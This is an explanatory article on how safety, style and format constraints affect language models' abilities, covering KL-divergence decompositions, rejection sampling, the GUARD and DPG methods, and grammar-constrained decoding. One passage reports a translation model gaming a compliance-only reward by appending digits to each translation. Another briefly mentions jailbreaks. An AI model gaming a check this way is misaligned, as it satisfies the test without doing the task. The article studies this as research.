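# Whether a language model keeps its abilities under a safety or style constraint

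## What it means for a constrained model to keep its abilities

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by generating a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers seldom want every reply the model could give. They may require it to cause no harm, to be polite, or to answer in JSON, a text format that other software can read. They can impose such a rule by fine-tuning the model, which means changing its weights through further training on chosen examples or with rewards. They can also state the rule in the prompt or discard outputs that break it.

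A safety or style constraint may reduce a model's skill. For example, a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests can do worse on unrelated tests, a drop researchers call an alignment tax. Part of the loss may be unavoidable, because the constraint excludes replies in which the model showed its skill. The rest comes from imperfect training or sampling, which changes behavior that the constraint allows. A little probability theory is enough to separate these two parts.

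### Outputs, rules and probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over finished outputs. The base model is the model before the constraint is imposed, and it may already have been trained to follow instructions. We write a(y) for the probability that the base model produces the output y.

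A constraint is a test that accepts or rejects a finished output y, with b(y) = 1 if y passes and b(y) = 0 if it fails. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) made early use of such tests in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Some checked for a single required word, and others used a classifier to judge whether a text was "very positive" or clickbait. Qualities that come in degrees, such as politeness, can be tested the same way by setting a threshold.

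The test itself can be wrong. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and point out that a project can fail at either step. A politeness test that accepts sarcasm will let sarcastic replies through however well the engineers enforce it. The discussion below takes the test as given.

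### The ideal constrained distribution

Delete from the base model's distribution every output that fails the test, then scale up the rest until the probabilities sum to one again. The result is the ideal constrained distribution:

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) b(y).

The acceptance rate Z is the probability that a single output of the base model passes the test. Anyone who can run the base model and the test can sample from g exactly by rejection sampling, which means drawing outputs until one passes and returning that one. Each draw produces a given acceptable output y with probability a(y), and failed draws are discarded without affecting later ones, so the returned outputs appear in proportion to a(y). Rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average, which is two if half of all outputs pass and a thousand if one in a thousand passes.

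Because g multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, 1/Z, it leaves their ratios alone. For any two acceptable outputs y and y′ that the base model can produce,

g(y′) / g(y) = a(y′) / a(y).

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Suppose the base model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences satisfy the rule. Under g, the ratio is still exactly 100. Kim and colleagues conclude that g does not distort the base model's knowledge or reasoning over outputs that respect the rule, so they designed their sampling method, GUARD, to stay close to g.

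Practical methods can distort these odds badly. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who wants the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model assigns 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else. Under g the correct name would remain about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`. Under constrained decoding, a common technique that blocks illegal tokens one step at a time, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70% and the correct name only to 20.12%. The decoder allowed the opening `matrix` because some legal names begin that way, and by the time it blocked `rank`, only poor ways to finish the name remained.

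### Splitting the change in two

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p||a) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / a(y) ).

The divergence KL(p||a) is the average, over outputs that p produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the output is under p than under a. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. KL(p||a) generally differs from KL(a||p), and KL(p||a) is infinite whenever p can produce something that a never produces.

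Now let p be any system that always obeys the rule. Every output it can give passes the test, and for such outputs a(y) = Z g(y). Substituting this into the definition gives

KL(p||a) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (Z g(y)) ) = KL(p||g) − log Z.

If p is g itself, the term KL(p||g) vanishes and what remains is KL(g||a) = −log Z. Hence

KL(p||a) = KL(p||g) + KL(g||a).

The term KL(g||a), equal to −log Z, is the intrinsic distortion. It depends only on the base model and the rule, so it remains even with a perfect sampler. It is 0.01 nats if 99% of the base model's outputs satisfy the rule, 0.69 nats if half do, and 4.6 nats if 1% do. The term KL(p||g) is the approximation error, the distance between what the constrained system outputs and the ideal distribution g. Better training or sampling can reduce it. Because this error cannot be negative, g is the closest to the base model of all distributions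 that always satisfy the rule.

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, showed that the KL divergence, though not a true distance, behaves in some respects like the square of one. The identity above is his analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. The ideal distribution g is the foot of the perpendicular from the base model to the set of distributions that satisfy the constraint, and the KL divergences for the two shorter sides of the triangle add up to the divergence for the hypotenuse.

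### A polite model that is wrong more often

A hypothetical example shows what these quantities do and do not measure. A base model has four possible replies to a question, and its developer requires replies to be polite.

| Reply | Base model | Ideal constrained distribution | A tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 0.30 | 0.545 | 0.40 |
| Correct and blunt | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.60 |
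| Wrong and blunt | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Share correct | 70% | 54.5% | 40% |

The acceptance rate is Z = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the intrinsic distortion is −log 0.55 = 0.598 nats. The rule doesn't change the odds between the polite replies, so the correct one remains 1.2 times as likely as the wrong one. But accuracy falls from 70% to 54.5%, because the rule removes the blunt replies, which included most of the correct ones.

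Kim and colleagues' conclusion about knowledge and reasoning therefore holds for comparisons between acceptable outputs, but not for accuracy. The effect on accuracy depends on whether correct replies satisfy the rule more or less often than wrong ones. In this model, 83% of wrong replies are polite, against 43% of correct ones. If the two shares were equal, accuracy would stay at 70% whatever the value of Z. If the developer required bluntness instead, Z would be 0.45 and the intrinsic distortion would be larger, at 0.799 nats, but accuracy would rise to 89%. The size of the distortion therefore does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Whether language models' friendly replies are more likely to be wrong is an empirical question that experiments on training for warmth address.

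The tuned model in the table is always polite but right only 40% of the time. Its approximation error is 0.4 log(0.4/0.545) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.455) = 0.043 nats, and its total divergence from the base model is 0.640 nats. Nats do not convert into percentage points at a fixed rate, so although this error is only about 7% of the total divergence, it accounts for nearly half of the lost accuracy (14.5 of the 30 percentage points between the tuned model and the base model).

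A model that always gives the correct polite reply has 100% accuracy, but its approximation error is 0.606 nats, fourteen times that of the bad model. Judged by closeness to g, it is a failure, though any user would prefer it. This changes if the developer adds correctness to the rule. A rule that accepts only polite and correct replies has Z = 0.30 and an intrinsic distortion of 1.204 nats, which equals this model's total divergence from the base model, so the approximation error drops to zero. How much of the divergence is forced by the rule and how much is added by training therefore depends on how the rule is written.

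### Models that obey most of the time

Ordinary fine-tuned models do not meet the identity's condition, because they compute next-token probabilities with the softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. As Kim and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can make a forbidden output rare but cannot eliminate it. A single forbidden output with a probability of one in a billion is enough to make KL(p||g) infinite. For these models, the identity can guide thinking about losses but cannot be used to calculate them.

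Something can still be computed. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the smallest divergence from the base model at which a system can obey with probability μ:

μ log(μ/Z) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − Z)).

In the politeness example, this comes to 0.409 nats for a model that is polite 95% of the time, 0.544 for one that is polite 99% of the time, and the full intrinsic distortion of 0.598 only for one that is always polite. Because the distortion rises gradually, a developer who tolerates a few lapses can reduce it somewhat.

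*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) avoids the infinite divergence in another way, by using a family of divergences that stay finite when a model sometimes breaks the rule. It splits the distance from g into a leakage penalty, which depends only on how often the model breaks the rule, and a shape divergence, which compares the proportions among the model's valid outputs with those in g. The shape divergence therefore extends the idea of approximation error to models that sometimes break the rule.

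Leakage and shape are worth separating because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and g assigns the valid ones 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in those proportions, so only 7% of its probability would have to move to match g. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output, so 54% would have to move. Ranking the two by how often their outputs are valid would favor the second model, even though it is much further from g.

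### Odds, accuracy and variety

"Keeping its abilities" can therefore mean several things, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

By construction, g preserves relative odds. Kim and colleagues judge their method by how close it comes to g, and they say explicitly that they are not evaluating performance on downstream tasks. In their view, the needs of a task should shape the test b, and the sampler should then reproduce the resulting g. This position is coherent, but it gives whoever writes the test a good deal of responsibility.

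When most people ask whether safety training makes a model less capable, they mean task accuracy. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax this way, as the model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. This definition is easy to apply and measures something that matters directly to users, but it combines all the effects of training into one number. In the example above, the tuned model's 30-point drop would look the same whether the rule had forced all of it or none of it.

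Variety of outputs is the easiest of the three to overlook, because neither a compliance test nor a single-answer accuracy test detects its loss. Dymetman notes that training that rewards only compliance gives the highest reward both to a model that always repeats one valid answer and to a model that keeps the full range of valid answers. Korbak and colleagues call the first outcome distribution collapse. They argue that it would occur even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the reward gives no credit for keeping a spread of outputs. Sampling a range of answers shows how uncertain the model is, and a user who compares several answers often gets a better result than from the single most probable one.

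These goals can conflict even in a tiny model. The ideal distribution g keeps the odds and all the variety that the rule permits, but in the politeness example it loses accuracy. The model that always gives the correct polite reply is perfectly accurate but has no variety.

### The same rule on different prompts

So far the prompt has been fixed, but in use a model faces many prompts, each with its own distribution of replies, its own g and its own Z. The training method in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates Z separately for each prompt. In one experiment, T5 had to write number words as digits when translating English into French, so that "two" became "2" and not "deux". At the start, only 0.6% of its translations did so. If every sentence had that acceptance rate, the intrinsic distortion would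 be 5.1 nats.

They tracked translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. Some loss was unavoidable because the references almost never used digits, but any further loss depended on the training method. Under Reinforce, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here rewarded only compliance, the model learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation, which satisfied the test but ruined the BLEU score. A variant that penalized moving away from the base model kept the model so close to it that compliance hardly improved. The method that aimed at g for each prompt raised compliance to 70% with almost no drop in BLEU. All three runs had the same base model and rule, and so the same intrinsic distortion.

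At the other extreme, the rule forbids almost nothing the model would say. When a user asks how to bake bread, nearly every reply the model might give is harmless, so under a safety rule Z is close to 1 and −log Z is close to 0. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the corresponding result for rules that act on one token at a time. The accumulated penalty, which it calls a "projection tax", is small when the model already favours valid continuations. Turning the base model into g moves a share 1 − Z of its probability, so the share of correct replies can change by at most 1 − Z. If Z is 0.999, the rule can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

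This makes harmless prompts a good place to look for approximation error. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares, across languages, how much usefulness safety training removes on benign queries, meaning those where a helpful answer is safe and expected. Its baseline is a model without safety training, so weaknesses the model already had in a language do not count. The rule itself cannot explain a substantial loss on these prompts, because the base model already follows it there almost perfectly and could have kept answering as before. But the same weights produce every reply, so training that changes replies to dangerous requests can also change replies to harmless ones.

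## Requiring one word or a happy ending: the GUARD experiments

Rejection sampling reproduces the ideal distribution g exactly, but it needs more draws when the rule is harder to satisfy. GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues, gives up some closeness to g for speed. They tested it in two experiments. In one, every text from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, had to contain the word "amazing". With rejection sampling, the model writes about 435 texts of 30 tokens for each one that passes. In the other, GPT-2, an older and smaller model, had to give sad stories a happy ending.

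The two base models have acceptance rates of about 0.0023 for the required word and 0.005 for the happy ending, so the intrinsic distortion, −log Z, is 6.1 and 5.3 nats respectively. Each rule rejects more than 99% of its base model's outputs, whereas a safety rule applied to ordinary questions rejects almost none.

### Why fine-tuning alone does not reach g

The obvious way to avoid the wasted draws is to train a model whose ordinary output already follows g. One obstacle is that the softmax never returns exactly zero, so any method that only changes the weights leaves forbidden text some probability. This includes PPO and DPO, two standard ways of training on human preferences. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule against the word "bad". A developer could sample many texts, delete those containing the word and fine-tune on the rest. The model would then write "bad" less often,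 but it would probably need a huge dataset to learn the rule, since the remaining texts contain no example of what to avoid.

Constrained decoding gives zero probability to texts that break the rule, but it distorts the relative probabilities of permitted texts, as it did with the PyTorch function names. For example, if the rule forbids the word "malaria", many natural continuations of "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" break it, so this opening is less likely under g than under the base model. A decoder that only blocks the word produces the opening as often as before and then completes it less naturally.

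To follow g one token at a time, a model must therefore account for how likely each partial text is to pass once completed. Theorem 1 of Kim and colleagues states that, for some base models and rules, no efficient token-by-token model can equal g if P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but cannot be found quickly.

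The proof uses satisfiability puzzles, where the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. For example, the clauses might be "x1 or not x2 or x3" and "not x1 or not x3". Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false solves this puzzle, but setting only x2 to true makes the first clause false. Finding out whether a long puzzle has an answer is hard, even though checking a proposed answer is quick.

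Suppose a base model can write any puzzle followed by any proposed answer, and a rule accepts the text only if the answer solves the puzzle. Under g, every text is a correctly solved puzzle. If an efficient token-by-token model had exactly this distribution, anyone could give it a puzzle without an answer and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the puzzle's tokens. The product would be positive if the puzzle had a solution and zero if it had none, because no acceptable text begins with an unsolvable puzzle. This calculation would quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which contradicts P ≠ NP. Rejection sampling avoids the contradiction because it checks only finished texts.

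The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that requiring the word "amazing" is hard. Kim and colleagues say that they have no proof for simple word rules and only doubt that a method exists. Some rules are easy, such as requiring the text to begin with certain words, because generation can start from those words. The theorem also rules out only an exact match, so a very good approximation may still be possible.

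Later work found that even simple rules can be hard in the worst case. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, consider the rule that a text must have a fixed length. They construct a model that writes random values for a puzzle's variables, stops if the values solve the puzzle, and otherwise adds one more token. The acceptance rate for the shorter length is therefore the share of possible assignments that solve the puzzle. Computing this rate exactly requires counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. This model is as artificial as the one in Theorem 1, but Pachet and Roy connect the result to the familiar tendency of language models to miss by one syllable when asked for a line of exactly twelve.

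In an early test of plain fine-tuning, described in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". They set 500 aside for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. When the model fitted the validation texts best, only 56% of its outputs contained the word. Further training raised the share, but by then the model was overfitting (memorizing its training texts).

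### Rejection sampling from an approximation

GUARD combines training with rejection sampling. The developer first obtains a model a′ that approximates g and so satisfies the rule fairly often. At run time, the system samples from a′ instead of the base model and rejects any output that breaks the rule. Every returned output therefore satisfies the rule, even if a′ approximates g poorly. The quality of the approximation affects only how long sampling takes and how closely the returned outputs follow g.

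Let Z′ be the acceptance rate of a′, and g′ the distribution of the returned outputs. By the same reasoning as for the base model, g′(y) = a′(y) b(y) / Z′, so a′(y) = Z′ g′(y) for every output that passes. Substituting this into the definition of KL(g||a′) gives Theorem 2 of Kim and colleagues:

KL(g||a′) = KL(g||g′) − log Z′.

The left side, KL(g||a′), is the distance from g to the trained model before any filtering. On the right, KL(g||g′) is the distance that remains after filtering, and −log Z′ is the log of the average number of draws the system needs per output. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most KL(g||a′). Training that reduces KL(g||a′) therefore lowers the upper limit on both the remaining distance and the number of draws.

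If a′ is simply the base model, the error is zero and all 6.1 nats in the "amazing" experiment come from the low acceptance rate. A model that always writes the same acceptable sentence never has a sample rejected, but its error is huge. GUARD uses an a′ between these extremes. It loses some fidelity compared with plain rejection sampling, which is exact, unless a′ has the right proportions among its acceptable outputs.

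The error term, KL(g||g′), has g first, whereas the approximation error defined earlier, KL(p||g), has it second. With g first, the measure is large when the system rarely produces outputs that g produces often, so it is sensitive to lost variety. The two versions generally give different values, and adding KL(g||g′) to the intrinsic distortion does not give the total distance from the base model.

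### Three ways to build the approximation

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining a′. The easiest, constraint-aware prompting, puts the rule into the prompt and needs no training. For example, they prompted Gemma-2B with "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" and GPT-2 with "This is a happy ending story:". But this method isn't optimized to reduce KL(g||a′), so a prompt can make the word more frequent while also changing the rest of the text.

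Khalifa's team had tried supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. Its training objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(g||a′), because the accepted texts are samples from g. The difficulty is that few samples are accepted. At an acceptance rate of 0.0023, a budget of 800,000 draws yields only about 1,840 training texts.

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) draws its training texts from a′ itself. Each draw that fails the rule gets weight zero. Each draw that passes gets the weight

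g(y) / a′(y) = a(y) b(y) / (Z a′(y)),

and the update raises the log-probability of y in proportion to this weight. The algorithm estimates Z as it goes along, and the other quantities are easy to compute for a given text. In the politeness example, the tuned model gave the correct polite reply a probability of 0.40, against 0.545 under g, and the wrong polite reply 0.60, against 0.455. DPG would weight the first by 1.36 and the second by 0.76, so on balance training would shift probability toward the correct reply. A reward for politeness alone would treat the two replies alike and leave the imbalance in place.

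DPG has the same objective as fine-tuning on filtered samples, but it gets more accepted texts as a′ improves. Early in training it has the same shortage, because a′ starts as the base model. Kim and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They drew 10,000 texts from the prompted model, fine-tuned the base model on those that passed, and continued with DPG. The prompt is used only to start training, and DPG then has a chance to correct the distortions the prompt introduced.

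*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* reports 17 earlier experiments with DPG in which GPT-2 had to include certain words or satisfy a classifier. DPG stayed closer to the ideal distribution than three reinforcement learning methods did, but its average compliance was below 100% after 30,000 training steps. One of the three methods rewarded compliance and penalized moving away from GPT-2. When the rule was that texts be "very positive", two sentences made up about 80% of that method's 10,000 outputs. GUARD's rejection step addresses DPG's incomplete compliance.

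### The cost of the word "amazing"

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B generated 30 tokens starting from only the beginning-of-text marker. With 800,000 training draws, warm-started DPG raised the acceptance rate about 180-fold, from 0.0023 to 0.416. The system then needs an average of 2.4 draws per accepted text, compared with 435 for plain rejection sampling. After about 1,850 accepted texts, it has used fewer draws in total than plain rejection sampling, even counting the training draws.

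Fine-tuning on filtered samples also raised the acceptance rate greatly, but progress stalled. For every fine-tuned version that Kim and colleagues tested, some warm-started DPG model had both a higher acceptance rate and a smaller error. Prompting gave a high acceptance rate immediately, but the distribution of accepted texts was far from g.

For warm-started DPG, KL(g||g′) was 0.633 nats. If this figure and the acceptance rate of 0.416 describe the same trained model, its total distance by Theorem 2 is 0.633 + 0.877 = 1.51 nats, about a quarter of the original 6.1. Kim and colleagues call the remaining distortion minimal, but it is less negligible than that suggests, since texts drawn from g are, as a geometric average, 1.9 times less likely under g′. However, the 0.633 nats are for a whole text, which is only 0.02 nats per token over 30 tokens.

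For comparison, Kim and colleagues tested a crude sampler that let Gemma-2B write freely and, if "amazing" had not appeared by the 29th token, forced it in as the last one. Like GUARD, this sampler satisfies the rule every time, so a compliance test would give both a perfect score. It needs only one draw, but its distance from g was 6.06 nats, almost exactly the distance between g and the unmodified base model. This is because the sampler produces any text with "amazing" before the last token exactly as often as the base model does, which is 435 times less often than g. Nearly all its other texts have the word forced in at the end.

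More computation can reduce the remaining error. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts an output with a probability that depends on g(y)/a′(y), so it discards some of the texts that a′ produces too often. *disco* (2023), which presents a software toolkit for these methods, reports an earlier run with GPT-2 and the same word. The trained model included "amazing" in 57% of its texts and was 1.47 nats from the target. Quasi-rejection sampling kept only a tenth of the texts, but all of those kept contained the word, and the distance fell to 0.08 nats. Kim and colleagues tried the same technique on a deliberately poor approximation, measuring divergence only by where "amazing" appeared in the text. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many draws as GUARD, and cutting it by 90% took almost ten times as many.

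A different approach wastes fewer draws while still sampling exactly from g. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records openings that can no longer lead to a valid output and excludes them from later draws. This suits rules that a text can break early, such as the grammar of a programming language. It would probably help little with "amazing", because almost any unfinished text could still include the word.

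### A sad story with a happy ending

The second experiment is closer to how people use language models, since the model continues a given text and the rule depends on a score. Kim and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories. They gave it the first two sentences of a sad story, such as one about an uncle who cannot afford health care and falls ill. The completed story passed if an emotion classifier gave its last sentence a probability above 0.98 of expressing joy.

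GUARD raised the acceptance rate about 60-fold, from 0.005 (one completion in 200) to 0.306, so the system needed an average of 3.3 draws per story. Much as before, fine-tuning on filtered samples leveled off, while DPG kept improving and was more efficient with the warm start. Prompting raised the acceptance rate less than it had for Gemma-2B, which Kim and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's smaller size. The test was narrow because they used only five openings, those with the lowest scores for positive sentiment.

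### What prompting did to variety

Kim and colleagues used two measures of how much variety each method kept. Self-BLEU scores each of 100 outputs on how much its short word sequences overlap with those in the other 99. For the second measure, they converted outputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged the similarity of 10,000 random pairs. Higher values mean less variety on both measures. The two experiments used different embedding models, so the similarity figures are comparable only within an experiment.

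| Rule and method | Self-BLEU, 2-word runs | Self-BLEU, 5-word runs | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": g | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| "Amazing": GUARD with DPG | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "Amazing": prompting, then filtering | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending: g | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Happy ending: GUARD with DPG | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Happy ending: prompting, then filtering | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

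DPG stayed close to g on every measure. Prompted outputs shared nearly five times as many five-word runs as g's outputs under the word rule, and about 1.6 times as many under the happy-ending rule. The prompted outputs had also passed through the filter, so the loss of variety came from the prompt, not the rule.

Prompting also changed where the required word appeared. Under g, "amazing" was spread fairly evenly over the 30 tokens, and DPG preserved this. Prompted texts mostly had the word near the beginning, as in one that opens "3 most amazing facts about marine animals", and the same happened with "restaurant" and "world". Prompted texts also tended to be generic, whereas the DPG texts were about particular things, such as a 17-day trip to Uzbekistan.

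In the stories, the corresponding fault was turning cheerful too soon. In the first new sentence of one prompted continuation, the sick uncle "got home healthy", and the story then moves on to sharing a kitchen with the children. In a DPG continuation, an aunt buys him medicine, and he gradually recovers and is grateful. The rule applied only to the last sentence, so it did not require the middle of the story to change.

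This is fair evidence against prompting small models, but it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Kim and colleagues note that the distortion is especially severe in the "amazing" experiment because the model has no prompt to continue. Models trained to follow instructions may also respond to a stated rule quite differently from Gemma-2B and GPT-2.

### How much closeness to g says about ability

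The paper's abstract claims that GUARD gives strict guarantees without compromising language models' "generative capabilities". Its evidence for this is closeness to g and the measures of variety and position. Neither experiment included a downstream task, such as recalling a fact or solving a problem.

Closeness to g limits how much a task score can change, but only loosely. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of correct outputs under two distributions can differ by at most √(KL/2). This is 56 percentage points for 0.633 nats, and 20 points even for the 0.08 nats in the *disco* run. The actual change may be far smaller, particularly since the errors that Kim and colleagues looked at concerned style and placement, but only a test of the ability itself could show this. Kruszewski and colleagues later ran such a test with the same kind of target distribution, counting the formal proofs that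 a trained model got right.

The trained model a′ also learns only one rule on one kind of prompt, and a new rule requires new training. The developer can preserve general abilities by switching back to the unchanged base model for everything else. Anyone who wanted to use a′ as a general assistant would have to measure how the training had affected its other skills.

### From one word to harmlessness

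Kim and colleagues suggest that GUARD could keep a model within ethical guidelines "while achieving minimal loss of helpfulness", and that it could resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract forbidden content. They tested neither claim. In their conference slides, they argue that safety suits the method because an output is either safe or unsafe, whereas human preference is a matter of degree. Some safety rules are that clear-cut, but many developers start from a risk score and have to choose a threshold, as in the happy-ending experiment.

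Under a safety constraint, plain rejection sampling would need almost no extra samples on harmless requests, where Z is close to 1. GUARD's training would matter for prompts on which the base model usually gives a harmful reply. A successful jailbreak creates such prompts, but the developer cannot know them all in advance. For an unfamiliar attack, the acceptance rate of a′ might be low. Replies that fail the test would still be rejected, but finding one that passes could take very long.

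Two later papers apply the same ideal distribution to safety. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a reasoning model is trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own answers after a safety filter has removed the unsafe ones. Most answers to harmless prompts pass the filter, so on those prompts the method avoids the data shortage of the "amazing" experiment. The paper relies on the same two-part identity and treats the effect of imperfect fine-tuning separately.

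In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) say that rejection sampling of whole replies often takes too much computation. Their system checks a reply one passage at a time with a guardrail model, a classifier for unsafe content. If a passage fails, the system goes back to the end of the previous one and tries again. They report that this produces far fewer unsafe outputs while preserving quality.

They also state a theorem that this procedure, without its extra measures for when it gets stuck, reproduces g exactly if an unsafe passage always makes the whole reply unsafe. A small example shows that the theorem cannot be right in general. Suppose a reply has two equally likely openings, both safe, and the next passage is safe 90% of the time after the first opening and 10% after the second. Under g, 90% of replies have the first opening. If the system redraws only the second passage, each opening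 still starts 50% of replies. The fault is the same as in the mosquito example, with passages in place of single words.

### Errors in the filter

GUARD enforces the test b even when b is wrong, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. In their samples, one accepted story about the sick uncle says "I hope someday he gets better" and ends by wishing luck, so it passes as a happy ending although he has not recovered. That story came from the prompted model, but DPG produced similar cases. In one, a badly behaved boy reforms, and the last sentence switches to a gift to the narrator's son.

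Such mistakes matter more when the desired outputs are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's stories end happily, and that the classifier accepts all of these along with 0.5% of the others. The classifier is wrong about only one story in 200, but about half of the stories it accepts are mistakes. Because g contains all the accepted stories in their original proportions, training the model to match g more closely cannot remove the mistakes. The problem is smaller for a safety filter on ordinary requests. If 1% of replies are harmful and the filter misses a tenth of those, only about one in a thousand accepted replies is harmful.

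A filter can also be too strict, and for some rules this is unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) covers undecidable policies, where no program can judge every possible output correctly. Some rules about what a computer program will do when it runs are undecidable. Under the paper's assumptions, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. With such a filter, GUARD would never return those permitted outputs, even if the base model could write them well. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact filter exists in principle, but no general procedure can construct it for every maximum length.

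## Requiring JSON: what the format request costs and what the decoder costs

A short program can check exactly whether a finished text is valid JSON, and it can often reject an invalid one at the first wrong character, because a JSON object must open with a curly brace and close every quotation mark and bracket. Developers can therefore enforce the format while the model is writing, which wastes far less computation than discarding finished texts. They usually ask for JSON in the prompt as well. Either step might change the answers inside the JSON, and researchers disagree about which harms them more.

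### How token masking works

Most software enforces a format by token masking, the form of constrained decoding that went wrong with the PyTorch function names. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program called a parser tracks where the text stands in the format's rules and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. When a formal grammar defines the format, researchers call this grammar-constrained decoding.

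*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the flaw in this method with a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The base model gives each of the eight possible strings a probability of 1/8. Three of them pass, so Z is 3/8 and the ideal distribution g gives each passing string a probability of 1/3.

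With masking, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because both can lead to a valid string. If it is 1, the mask forces the other two digits to be 0, so 100 comes out half the time. If it is 0, the second digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it determines the third, so 010 and 001 each come out a quarter of the time.

| String | Base model | Ideal distribution g | Masking |
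|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two valid strings begin with 0 and only one begins with 1, but masking gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the first character. The mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on the probability of reaching one.

In general, let Z₁ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Masking then produces a valid text y with probability

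a(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

These factors depend on the path. For 100 they are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and dividing 1/8 by their product, 1/4, gives 1/2. For 001 they are 1, 1 and 1/2, and dividing 1/8 by their product, 1/2, gives 1/4. Under g, the divisor is Z for every valid text.

The approximation error here is only 0.06 nats, compared with an intrinsic distortion of 0.98, but under other rules the approximation error is the larger of the two. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Parser Already Knows* that uses strings of five binary digits. The rule permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1. Under g, each of the 17 valid strings has a probability of 1/17. Masking produces 00000 half the time, so the approximation error is 0.75 nats, while the intrinsic distortion is 0.63.

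### Repairing the decoder

For an exact correction, the decoder should multiply each possible next token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without the constraint, would produce a valid text. In the three-digit example, this chance is 1/2 after an opening 0 and 1/4 after an opening 1. The decoder would then open with 0 twice as often as with 1, and all three strings would be equally likely. For a real model, computing this chance exactly is rarely practical, so the available methods estimate it or avoid computing it.

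An early method for making this estimate, ASAp (Park and colleagues, 2024), starts by treating every opening as certain to succeed and lowers the estimate whenever a sample reaches a dead end. Its output eventually approaches g, but Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. When they had Llama-3.1-8B write test files for the SQLite database program, 100 samples from ASAp were further from g than samples from plain masking. Rejection sampling was also slow, because only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples followed the grammar.

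Their own method uses a Markov chain, in which each draft is a random revision of the one before. The chain starts with a masked output, cuts it off at a random point and writes a new ending, again with masking. It then keeps either the old or the new version, depending on each version's likelihood under the base model, adjusted for how readily masking produces that version. Every draft is valid, and the output gets closer to g the longer the chain runs.

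Sequential Monte Carlo sampling writes several drafts in parallel. In its basic form, it multiplies each draft's weight at every step by the share of the model's probability that falls on tokens the mask allows. A draft therefore loses weight when the mask forces it onto an improbable path. The method then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones.

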